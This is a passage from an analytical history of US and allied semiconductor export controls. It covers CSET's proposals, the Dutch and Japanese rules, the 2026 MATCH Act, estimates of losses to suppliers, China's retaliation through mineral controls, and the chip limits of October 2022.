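Changing the Wassenaar list was the obvious way to align the allies' controls, but Wassenaar's 42 members, including Russia, decide by consensus. In January 2021 Khan expected agreement to be slow and difficult. Taiwan, home of the most important foundry, cannot join because of its legal status, although it bases its own control list on Wassenaar's.

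Even a change to the Wassenaar list would not have been enough, because each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Two countries can control the same machine while one allows its sale to SMIC and the other refuses.

Khan proposed a new forum made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Its members would agree on what to control, how strictly to license it and which companies to list, then change their national laws to match. If a firm from a member country moved production outside the forum, the members would extend their controls to the goods it made there. Khan wanted them to control an item only if all the countries that produced it took part and China could not make it.

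Different products would have needed different groups of countries:

| Product | Governments Khan wanted to control it |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands, with the United States and Germany for key parts |
| Immersion machines | Netherlands, Japan |
| Machines that coat and develop photoresist | Japan |
| Atomic layer etching tools | United States, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Advanced ion implanters | United States, Japan, Taiwan |
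| Inspection tools | United States and Japan; for some types also the Netherlands, Germany, Israel, South Korea or France |
| Electron-beam and laser lithography, used to make photomasks | United States, Japan, Germany, Sweden |
| Photoresists | United States, Japan, South Korea |

Japan appears in almost every row of the table, and Khan thought it was more inclined to cooperate than the Netherlands. Sweden, Israel and France are not among the seven proposed members, so the forum would have covered the main machines but not every supplier of the products on Khan's list.

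### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

The allies did not set up this forum. The United States announced its broad controls in October 2022 without them, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own rules in 2023.

Japan has required licences for 23 categories of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. The categories extend well beyond Nikon's immersion lithography machines to include etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools. The rules formally apply to exports to every country, not only China. The Dutch kept their ban on EUV exports to China and began to require licences for the more advanced immersion machines in September 2023.

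The two countries adopted these rules by choice, closing much of the loophole that Khan and Flynn had identified in April 2020. But the rules came nine and eleven months after the American ones, and Chinese fabs could use that time to buy machines they expected to lose access to. The rules also require licences rather than banning sales outright. Khan had wanted all the producing countries to adopt a presumption of denial, but a Japanese official can approve a sale that an American official would refuse.

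The allies also continued to allow sales of older immersion machines. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of them and use repeated exposures to make advanced chips. The group favours tighter controls, so it has an incentive to overstate the gap in the existing ones, but SMIC's 7 nm chips support its point.

### Servicing and components

A chipmaking machine needs spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers throughout its life. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced fabs. Dutch and Japanese firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service their equipment in those fabs, including machines they could no longer sell there.

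FDD Action argues that ending this service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. In April 2020, Khan and Flynn made a similar prediction about Chinese fabs, which Khan later came to regard as speculative.

SMIC's record gives some reason to share Khan's doubts. Although American toolmakers have been under restrictions since October 2022, SMIC has mass-produced 7 nm chips. Either its own staff can maintain many of the American tools, or it gets parts and help from elsewhere. Lithography machines may be harder to maintain, and a fab that lost American, Dutch and Japanese support at once would be worse off than one that lost only American support. The prediction could still be right, but nobody has tested it.

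A separate problem is that a government can ban sales of a finished machine while its companies still sell lenses, lasers or valves to a Chinese firm building a rival one. Khan had raised this problem for EUV machines. China's leading immersion machine reportedly contains Zeiss lenses, which suggests that the problem now affects immersion machines too.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close these gaps. Its sponsors wanted to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts. The CSET papers define chokepoints similarly.

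According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would have banned exports of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography systems, including immersion machines, to anywhere in China. It would also have written restrictions on five Chinese chip companies into law. CNAS lists them as SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers ChangXin and YMTC, and says the ban would cover imports, servicing and technical support.

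The bill would have given the allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would expand the foreign direct product rule to cover their companies' equipment. In 2020 it had used the rule to control chips made in Taiwan for Huawei, because they were made with American tools. The bill would have extended this approach one step earlier in the supply chain, to Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines that relied on American technology.

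The March draft of the *MATCH Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) states, as part of its rationale, that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied technology or components. A June version, which Representative Michael Baumgartner submitted (US House of Representatives, 2026), would have given officials 90 days to identify key chokepoint equipment and facilities and required them to update the list every year for five years. These updates would have let officials drop tools that China had learned to make.

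Supporters of the bill argue that the present arrangement is ineffective because China can still get important machines and repairs, and unfair because foreign companies get the business that American ones have to turn down. They can also argue that voluntary alignment has been slow, since Japan and the Netherlands took roughly twice as long as the 150-day deadline to bring in their rules after October 2022.

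### The allies' objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making decisions that the Dutch government regards as its own. It has called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He said the restrictions went much too far and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China.

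IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that the MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The bill would also affect Japanese companies such as Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron.

Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice over the bill by June 2026, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In the autumn they also took their case to Brussels. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them unilaterally, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

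The Netherlands already blocks exports of EUV machines and requires licenses for exports of the better immersion machines. The two governments therefore agree on having controls but disagree about older machines, servicing and who decides. Šefčovič's position is close to Khan's original plan, in which the producing countries would agree on their controls together. The United States replies that the allies have not closed the servicing gap in three years of consultation.

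Using the foreign direct product rule against an ally also risks pushing its manufacturers to stop using American technology, and the rule works only while they depend on it. This risk was small in Huawei's case because TSMC could not replace the American tools in its fabs to keep one customer. ASML and Tokyo Electron would have more to gain by removing American parts from their machines, which could free them to sell to a whole country. Khan had warned that broad unilateral controls would lead customers to buy equivalent technology from non-American suppliers. Replacing critical parts would take years, so threatening to apply the rule would probably work at first but could become less effective later.

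Some American legislators also had doubts. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the proposal too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. But on 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a version of the MATCH Act, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said this version was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that foreign companies may currently sell to China. The House had not yet voted, and Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the measure.

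## Estimating the losses to suppliers and the risk of retaliation

Dutch ministers' worries about ASML's sales repeat a dispute from 2020, when analysts disagreed about how much a supplier loses if its government closes off part of the Chinese market. In January 2021, Khan collected figures from shareholder reports on how much the main firms depended on that market:

| Firm | Product | Share of revenue from China |
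|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking tools | 29% |
| Tokyo Electron | Chipmaking tools | 18% |
| Lam Research | Chipmaking tools | 16% |
| KLA | Chipmaking tools | 16% |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 15% |
| Intel | Chips | 27% |
| AMD | Chips | 26% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 24% |

For the toolmakers, these percentages overstate what Khan's proposal would have put at risk. They include sales of tools for older nodes, which the controls would not have covered, and probably also sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, which Khan was willing to let the toolmakers keep supplying. Foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of China's chipmaking capacity.

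### Khan's estimate for the toolmakers

Khan expected toolmakers to lose sales for about two years and very little after that, because the world would still want roughly as many chips as before. If Chinese firms could not build an advanced fab, TSMC, Samsung or Intel would eventually build the same capacity elsewhere and buy the same machines for it. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told investors much the same in January 2020, after the Dutch government had stopped the EUV sale to SMIC. He said that if ASML could not ship to one customer, it would ship to another.

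The two years come from the time it takes to build a leading-edge fab, about three years. Khan subtracted three months because toolmakers have a backlog of orders, three months because they would have some warning of the controls, and six months because they start delivering machines before a fab is finished.

Khan then estimated the loss in gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of making the goods:

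1. Fabs in China would spend a projected $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021.
2. American, Japanese and Dutch firms had 94 percent of the market, or about $12.5 billion.
3. Their gross margin was 45 percent, or $5.6 billion a year.
4. Over two years, they would lose $11.2 billion if governments cut off every fab in China.

A narrower control would reduce the loss to $8.2 billion with a limit at 45 nm, $6.3 billion at 28 nm and $920 million at 16 nm.

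Khan suggested that governments pay the firms this amount as research funding. A firm that loses a sale also avoids the cost of building the machine, so replacing the lost margin should leave it no worse off. The industry was spending about $9.4 billion a year on research into fab equipment. If toolmakers took the whole loss out of their research budgets, a 45 nm limit would cut those budgets by about 44 percent for two years, while a 16 nm limit would cut them by about 5 percent.

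The estimate depends on other fabs replacing all of the lost Chinese demand. Khan acknowledged that Chinese subsidies encourage extra purchases that nobody else would make. If fabs outside China were already full, chip prices would also rise until their owners added capacity, which could take years. Companies and consumers who buy chips would then bear part of the cost, and Khan's figures don't include that part.

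### Boston Consulting Group's forecast for chipmakers

The most pessimistic forecast of 2020 came from *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan 2020). The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, produced the study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. It attributed the American industry's success to a "virtuous circle". American firms had 48 percent of world chip sales and spent about 17 percent of their revenue on research, which led to better products and more revenue for research. The study warned that a large loss of sales could reverse this process, with lower revenue leading to less research and weaker products, and so to further lost sales.

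Its model divides chips into 32 product types and estimates how much of each type Chinese device makers would buy from non-American suppliers. If a non-American supplier already had at least 10 percent of the world market, Chinese customers who were still free to buy American chips would replace 50 to 100 percent of those chips. If American firms had more than 90 percent of the market, they would replace none. Established alternatives existed for more than 70 percent of Chinese demand.

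| | Restrictions of early 2020 continue | United States bans all chip sales to Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost annual revenue | $36 billion (16%) | $83 billion (37%) |
| American share of world sales (48% in 2018) | 40% | 30% |
| Cut in American research spending | 13 to 25% | 30 to 60% |
| American jobs lost, in all industries | More than 40,000 | 124,000 |

Under the existing restrictions, the largest part of the loss ($19 billion) comes from Chinese companies that can still buy American chips but switch suppliers in case they are restricted next. Companies already on the Entity List account for only $8 billion. Any control could therefore reduce sales to firms it doesn't cover, because officials can't limit which firms fear being restricted.

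Under a complete ban, $25 billion of the $83 billion in losses would come in a second round, after American firms cut research and their products fall behind. This part is more speculative because it depends on how managers respond. The estimated 60 percent cut in research is based on the assumption that companies would sacrifice research to protect returns to shareholders.

The study used North American makers of telecommunications equipment as a precedent. After the dot-com crash, Lucent, Nortel and Motorola cut their combined annual research spending from $12 billion to $6.7 billion in five years. European competitors eventually bought all three firms' network businesses, and Chinese firms took 38 percent of the world market. The case shows that a leading industry may not recover from a sharp fall in revenue, but here revenue fell because demand collapsed, not because the firms lost one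 country's customers.

Khan and BCG disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because Khan was writing about chipmaking tools and BCG about chips. If a Chinese fab cannot buy an etching tool, a fab in another country will need one to make the missing chips, whereas blocking a GPU sale to a Chinese internet company does not create demand for a GPU elsewhere. Khan cited the BCG study in arguing against broad, unilateral controls, and warned that broad controls on chips could irreparably harm the American industry. BCG's warning therefore applies more to the October 2022 rules, which restricted chips as well as tools, than to CSET's proposal. Even those rules covered only advanced chips, far less than the complete ban BCG considered.

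### The case for narrower or joint controls

An earlier report from the think tank ITIF, *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019), forecast that controls on emerging technologies in general could lose firms between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in exports over five years, depending on how strict the controls were. That wide range was a reason to choose targets carefully.

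James Lewis of CSIS proposed two tests for export controls in May 2020. A control should not harm American companies more than it harms China, and it should not cover goods that China can buy from someone else. American controls on satellite parts had failed the second test because foreign manufacturers designed satellites without them. Lewis also warned that a ban on selling memory chips to China would give the Chinese memory maker YMTC a protected market.

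In *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership*, Ezell (2020) argued that the United States should control an emerging technology only while no other country could supply it. For chips, Ezell recommended joint controls with the same six partners that Khan named four months later.

Joint controls protect suppliers only in part. If Japan and the United States restrict the same tool, Tokyo Electron cannot take Applied Materials' Chinese customers, but Applied Materials still loses them. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in the first year if their chip sales in China ended suddenly and completely. Firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion of this, and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. The model assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, so the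 firms outside China are free to replace the American sales. If their governments stopped them, American firms would still lose the $77 billion, but these rivals would not have the extra revenue to spend on research.

### Toolmakers' sales in China since 2022

The toolmakers' Chinese sales grew under the controls. Gregory Allen of CSIS found that the combined sales of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. ASML and the main Japanese toolmakers also did better in China than elsewhere. A congressional committee reported that Chinese firms legally bought more than $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024 (Yang, 2025, *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China’s Chipmaking Industry*). That is nearly three times Khan's projection for 2021, although the two figures may cover different kinds of equipment.

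These sales do not show that Khan was right about the long run, because the losses Khan tried to estimate had not yet happened. Chinese fabs could still buy most older tools, and they bought early because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024, ASML's chief executive said that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less, since they were still putting the tools they had to use. By the first half of 2026, China's share of ASML's sales was back to roughly 16 percent, close to the figure in Khan's table.

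Some more direct evidence supports Khan's reasoning. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers and has no separate estimate for China. Allen concluded that the controls had changed which tools China bought and where the advanced ones went, but probably not total sales. However, Dassen had an obvious reason to reassure investors, and nobody can observe what sales would have been without the controls.

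Another CSIS paper argues that the controls divert revenue, and the research it pays for, from American toolmakers to Chinese and third-country ones. Rising sales don't rule this out, because a firm can sell more in a growing market while its share shrinks. But in 2023 Chinese toolmakers still supplied only a small share of the equipment that customers in China bought, 9.6 percent by CSIS's estimate or 15 percent by the research firm Bernstein's.

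### Moving production out of the United States

An American toolmaker can also respond by making its machines in another country. It can then ship to customers that its American factories are barred from supplying, unless the United States extends its rules to foreign-made goods. The company keeps the sale, but the United States loses jobs and some of its leverage.

The move abroad began well before the controls. CSET's 2022 paper *Preserving the Chokepoints* measured the floor space of the companies' main properties. Between 2005 and 2020, the overseas share rose from 13 to 40 percent at Applied Materials and from nothing to 67 percent at KLA. The companies said they went abroad for skilled workers, to be near Asian customers, or because they had bought a foreign firm. CSET found no public statement that gave trade tensions as the reason. But the three largest American toolmakers had all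 told investors they could supply Chinese firms on the Entity List from factories abroad if necessary.

More recent data suggest that they did something like this. CSIS compared American toolmakers' sales in China with US exports of these tools to China. In 2016, sales were 1.1 times exports, so nearly all the tools came from the United States. The ratio rose to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, when exports were about a third of sales. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift was originally a legal way to avoid the controls. Companies had other reasons to expand in Asia, but the ratio rose fastest after the controls tightened.

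CSET had therefore advised against controlling equipment unilaterally, months before the United States did so in October 2022. Extending the rules to foreign factories closes this route but gives customers a reason to avoid American technology altogether. According to CSIS's sources, some Chinese buyers now require toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

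### Nvidia, the suppliers and the AI boom

Nvidia has lost more visibly. When the United States restricted its H20 chip in April 2025, the company reported a $5.5 billion charge, according to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so it could not easily sell its unsold chips elsewhere. That October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, though he was lobbying against the restrictions at the time. New licensing rules have since made some sales possible again.

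However, Nvidia's total revenue from China, including Hong Kong, more than doubled from about $7.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to about $17.1 billion in the year that ended in January 2025. Its worldwide revenue grew faster, from $26.9 billion to $130.5 billion, so China's share halved from 26 to 13 percent.

It is hard to say how much the controls cost Nvidia over those three years. Its sales outside China grew about 5.7 times. If Chinese sales had kept pace, they would have reached around $41 billion, so Nvidia may have lost as much as $24 billion in the last year alone. But Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand. If every chip it kept out of China went to an American customer at the same price, it lost almost nothing. The loss was probably somewhere in between, and it would be much larger if the shortage ended and Nvidia had chips to spare.

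The AI boom also makes BCG's forecast hard to test. Varas and Varadarajan expected the restrictions of early 2020 alone to reduce the American share of world chip sales to 40 percent within three to five years. The restrictions became much stricter, but by the Semiconductor Industry Association's own count American firms had about half the market in 2024, slightly more than the 47 percent that Ezell reports for 2019. They might have done better still without controls, but they avoided the downward spiral that BCG feared because AI brought them more revenue for research than China ever had.

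BCG reported that leading American chip firms' median revenue fell by 4 to 9 percent in each of the three quarters after the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019. Memory prices also fell sharply that year, so the listing cannot account for the whole decline.

Comparing affected firms with similar unaffected firms better separates the effects of the controls from those of the market. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* makes this comparison for American companies whose Chinese customers became targets of export controls. It found that affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, became less profitable and employed fewer people. They were also more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. BCG had predicted that unrestricted trade would suffer too, but it expected Chinese customers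 to leave their American suppliers.

The study found no evidence that the suppliers' business moved home or to friendly countries, which counts against the idea that lost Chinese demand soon reappears elsewhere. But the study covers many kinds of suppliers, and Khan argued this only for the equipment and materials that fabs buy. The $130 billion also measures what investors expected rather than sales that companies lost. Investors who sold chip shares in those years may have been too pessimistic, since they could not foresee the boom.

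### What Khan expected China to do

China could also retaliate. In January 2021, Khan considered whether it might restrict exports of raw materials, penalise foreign companies or seize foreign-owned fabs, in addition to pushing harder for self-sufficiency. China had created an "unreliable entities" list in 2020 and had just allowed Chinese firms to sue companies that harmed them by obeying foreign export controls. Khan thought drastic action against foreign companies was unlikely, because it would drive away investment and know-how that China needed. Until then, China had been restrained, even leaving chips and chipmaking equipment off its list of retaliatory tariffs.

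An appendix to Khan's paper uses data from 2015 to 2018 to show how much the United States relied on China for chip materials. Net import reliance is the share of American consumption that domestic production does not cover. The last column adds when China began to require export licences.

| Material | China's share of US imports | US net import reliance | Chinese licensing began |
|---|---|---|---|
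| Rare earths | 80% | 100% | April 2025, for seven of them |
| Bismuth | 76% | 96% | February 2025 |
| Antimony | 60% | 84% | September 2024 |
| Germanium | 59% | Over 50% | August 2023 |
| Gallium | 50% | 100% | August 2023 |
| Indium | 36% | 100% | February 2025 |
| Tungsten | 31% | Over 50% | February 2025 |

Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough measure of dependence. About 80 percent of the rare earths Americans used came from China, compared with 50 percent of the gallium.

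Khan rated the danger from gallium as moderate. Manufacturers make nearly all chips from silicon and use gallium compounds mainly for special purposes such as defence and space. Other countries could also produce far more gallium. One estimate put the world's potential supply at 2,775 tonnes a year, compared with the 720 tonnes produced in 2019.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and some steps of chipmaking, were a more serious concern. China had briefly curbed exports of them in 2010. Japan responded by financing an Australian producer, and China's share of mining fell from 97 to 71 percent by 2018. The United States reopened its mine at Mountain Pass, California. But China still refined nearly all of the world's supply, including the output of Mountain Pass, so new mines alone could not end dependence on China.

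### China's mineral controls from 2023

In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its rules on immersion machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. It added graphite in October, the same month the United States tightened its chip rules, as the timeline in CSIS's *Collateral Damage* shows. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

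None of this made Washington relax its controls. China's restrictions on rare earths had a much greater effect. In April 2025, China began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May. China was responding to President Trump's tariffs, so these losses can't be attributed to the chip controls alone.

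Khan had judged each material mainly by its use in chips, but the pressure came through car factories. It came quickly because a car plant uses up its stock of magnets in weeks. A fab that loses access to new machines can keep using its old ones for years.

American export controls then became part of the trade negotiations. In late May 2025, the United States stopped sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July under a deal in which China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. Later that month, the administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to rare-earth magnets, though Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it.

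The clearest case came that autumn. On 29 September, the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October, China announced rare-earth controls modelled on the American rules. They would have covered goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any sales for making chips at 14 nm and below. After Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October, each government suspended its new rule for a year. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept the rare-earth licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

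The United States had thus given up a new export control to keep its supply of minerals, something it had not done in 2023 or 2024. It has also tried to reduce its dependence on China. In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years so that cheaper Chinese supplies could not put it out of business. Refineries and magnet factories are easier to build than EUV machines, but they still take years. Until they are running, China can threaten to cut off supplies whenever Washington considers a new control.

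## Turning the analysis into export rules, 2021 to 2026

The controls that the US government bargained over in 2025 did not exist when Khan published the last of the CSET papers in January 2021. An official commission adopted the papers' main proposals within two months. The government did not act until October 2022, and the measures it took were rather different from those the papers had proposed.

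### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The commission published its final report in March 2021.

The chip recommendations in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) closely follow CSET's. The commissioners expected controls on AI algorithms to fail because they were already widely available, and warned that sweeping controls on ordinary chips would badly damage American industry. They wanted to restrict high-end chipmaking equipment instead. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan would adopt a presumption of denial for sales to China of EUV and immersion machines, and of key EUV parts such as light sources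 and mirrors. The endnotes cite Khan's January 2021 paper on what each kind of machine can make.

For AI chips, the commissioners proposed much lighter rules. A company selling high-end AI chips to China would certify that nobody would use them for designated human rights abuses, and would report its buyers and the quantity each bought every quarter. The commissioners wanted to deter American firms from knowingly helping with abuses such as mass surveillance, but did not expect the rules to keep the technology from a determined adversary.

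They also drafted an executive order with a three-part test for new controls. Officials would have to target chokepoints where a control would hurt a rival's military more than American industry, account for the time and money the rival would need to make the product itself, and coordinate with any ally that could also supply it.

The Commission gave CSET's analysis official standing, but it was not an independent check on that analysis, because one of its 15 commissioners, Jason Matheny, had signed CSET's 2019 letter to the Commerce Department.

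### From CSET to the White House

Several people from CSET joined the Biden administration in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates policy across departments. In March, Matheny took a senior White House post on the same subject. Khan joined the council's technology staff and later advised the commerce secretary. Buchanan also joined the White House staff.

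The papers' main author was therefore working in the government while it prepared the 2022 rules. That gave the ideas an obvious route into policy, but it does not show whose view prevailed in any particular decision. Buchanan recalls that officials arrived already convinced of the importance of computing power, which suggests that the administration may have hired these analysts partly because it agreed with them.

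### Sullivan and the size of the lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at the Commission's summit in July 2021. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021), he worried that rivals would dominate critical supply chains and use them for coercion. By the following autumn, he was describing how the United States could use its own position in such supply chains.

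Sullivan gave the second speech on 16 September 2022 to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the Commission's work. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described the old policy as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said that for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

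This went beyond the Commission's goal of staying two generations ahead in chips. Under a sliding scale, officials let China buy better products as the frontier advances, so the gap stays about the same. If they keep the limit fixed, the gap grows with each new generation.

Sullivan also concluded from the war in Ukraine that export controls could not only prevent sales but also harm an adversary and wear down its forces over time. The United States and its allies had cut Russia off from much of their technology that year, and Sullivan said Russia was putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

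The government had already told Nvidia and AMD in late August that they needed licences to ship certain chips to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*.

### The chip limits of 7 October 2022

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and the means of making them. The full text of the rule is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

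A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

bits per operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800,

and

data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 16 × 312 = 4,992. Its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It only just meets both conditions, so officials probably set the limits with it in mind. The transfer-rate condition exempted chips that calculate quickly but are less useful in a large cluster because they exchange data slowly.

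Officials would review most applications under a presumption of denial, whether the buyer was a weapons laboratory or an internet company that wanted A100s for a shopping site.

The restriction also covered foreign-made chips. Under a new foreign direct product rule, a chip that reached the limits needed an American licence to enter China if its maker had used specified American technology, software or equipment. A Chinese company that had designed such a chip with certain American software also needed a licence to send the design abroad for manufacture. This dealt with the problem CSIS had raised in May 2020, that Chinese firms could get around a chip ban by having TSMC make chips they had designed themselves.

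A separate part of the rule required exporters to get a licence to supply specified chips and other items for a supercomputer in China. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 quadrillion double-precision (64-bit) calculations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit calculations per second, within about 1,200 cubic metres. The definition comes from scientific computing, but it also covers large AI clusters. An A100 performs about 9.7 trillion double-precision calculations per second with its ordinary circuits, so the 25,000 that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 would together perform more than twice the 64-bit limit.

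The bureau also applied a product rule to 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List, much as it had done with Huawei in 2020. They included the supercomputing centres that house Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight, and AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek.

### The limits on fabs, toolmakers and American staff

The bureau set separate limits for Chinese fabs, which its press release lists (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022)). A supplier needed a licence for anything under American jurisdiction if it knew the goods would help develop or produce chips at a fab in China that made any of the following:

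- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, if they use non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat;
- DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nm or less;
- flash storage chips with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial. Officials would decide case by case for fabs that belonged to multinational companies.

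Khan had proposed this approach for tools used at many nodes. An etching tool could go to a fab making 28 nm chips but not to one making 14 nm chips, so the supplier had to know what the fab made.

The bureau also added some advanced tools to the Commerce Control List and restricted goods for building chipmaking equipment in China. American citizens and residents needed a licence to support production at the restricted fabs, even if the goods they worked with were entirely foreign. The sudden departure of foreign engineers from Fujian Jinhua in 2018 gave officials good reason to expect that this licence requirement would hurt the fabs.

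The equipment controls took effect immediately, the limits on American staff five days later, and the chip controls on 21 October. A temporary licence let companies continue some work in China on products for use elsewhere.

None of this came through the process for "emerging and foundational technologies" that Congress had ordered in 2018. In March 2021, the Commission complained that the Commerce Department had not yet identified a single technology under that process. The process includes a public comment period before a control takes effect, which the bureau avoided by citing urgency.

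### How the rule differed from the advice

| | CSET papers, 2019 to January 2021 | NSCAI, March 2021 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips for civilian buyers in China | Keep selling for now | Keep selling, with certificates and quarterly reports | Presumption of denial above the limits |
| Chipmaking equipment | Deny; limit at 45 nm, or more sustainably at 28 or 16 nm | Deny high-end tools, starting with EUV and immersion lithography | Deny to Chinese logic fabs at 16 or 14 nm and below, and to advanced memory fabs |
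| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Could keep supplying them, with conditions | No separate proposal | Case-by-case review |
| Allies | Agree on controls together | Align with the Netherlands and Japan | Act first and seek agreement afterwards |

The rule's equipment controls are close to what Khan had outlined, except in their timing. The logic limit matches one of Khan's four thresholds, and the exception for multinationals resembles Khan and Flynn's April 2020 proposal.

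The October 2022 chip controls departed from the advice. Khan's decision procedure included chip controls only as a last step, once China lacked the fabs to replace imports. The United States imposed them while Chinese fabs could still buy immersion machines, which are among the most important chipmaking tools, from ASML. Flynn had warned against restricting chips while such tools were still on sale.

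The officials said this was because they could not separate military from civilian buyers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, made it harder to tell which products were for prohibited uses. CSET later found that resellers had supplied American AI chips to the Chinese military, which supports this explanation. Restricting chip sales also fits Sullivan's new goal, because if the United States wants the largest possible lead in computing power, it makes little sense to keep selling China the best chips while waiting for equipment controls to work.

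The rule was also unilateral. The bureau used that word for its new chip control and said it would make the control multilateral if an international regime adopted it. Officials said they had "briefed and consulted" close allies, which fell well short of the agreed, matching national laws Khan had wanted. The Dutch and Japanese equipment rules followed only in 2023.

Acting first left Chinese fabs less time to stockpile American tools than months of public negotiation would have, but they could still stockpile Dutch and Japanese ones.

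### How much did the papers matter?

The United States was restricting Chinese technology companies before CSET published anything on chips. The Trump administration began working to stop the EUV sale in 2018, the year its trade war with China started, and it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 its lawyers wrote the Huawei product rules, which gave Washington its first legal method for controlling chips made in Taiwan, and the 2022 rule reused that method. CSET's papers therefore cannot explain why Washington wanted to constrain China or how it developed that method.

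Concern about military supercomputing is older still. The 2022 text refers to the February 2015 listing of the supercomputing centres behind Tianhe-2, and to later listings in 2019 and 2021. Its stated reasons mostly concern nuclear weapons, missiles, military decision-making and surveillance, with AI as one of the technologies that serve those ends. Official reasons are partly legal argument, since a control has to rest on national security or foreign policy. Still, the department had spent seven years trying to keep processors out of Chinese weapons laboratories, and it could have arrived at a chip ban without Khan's work.

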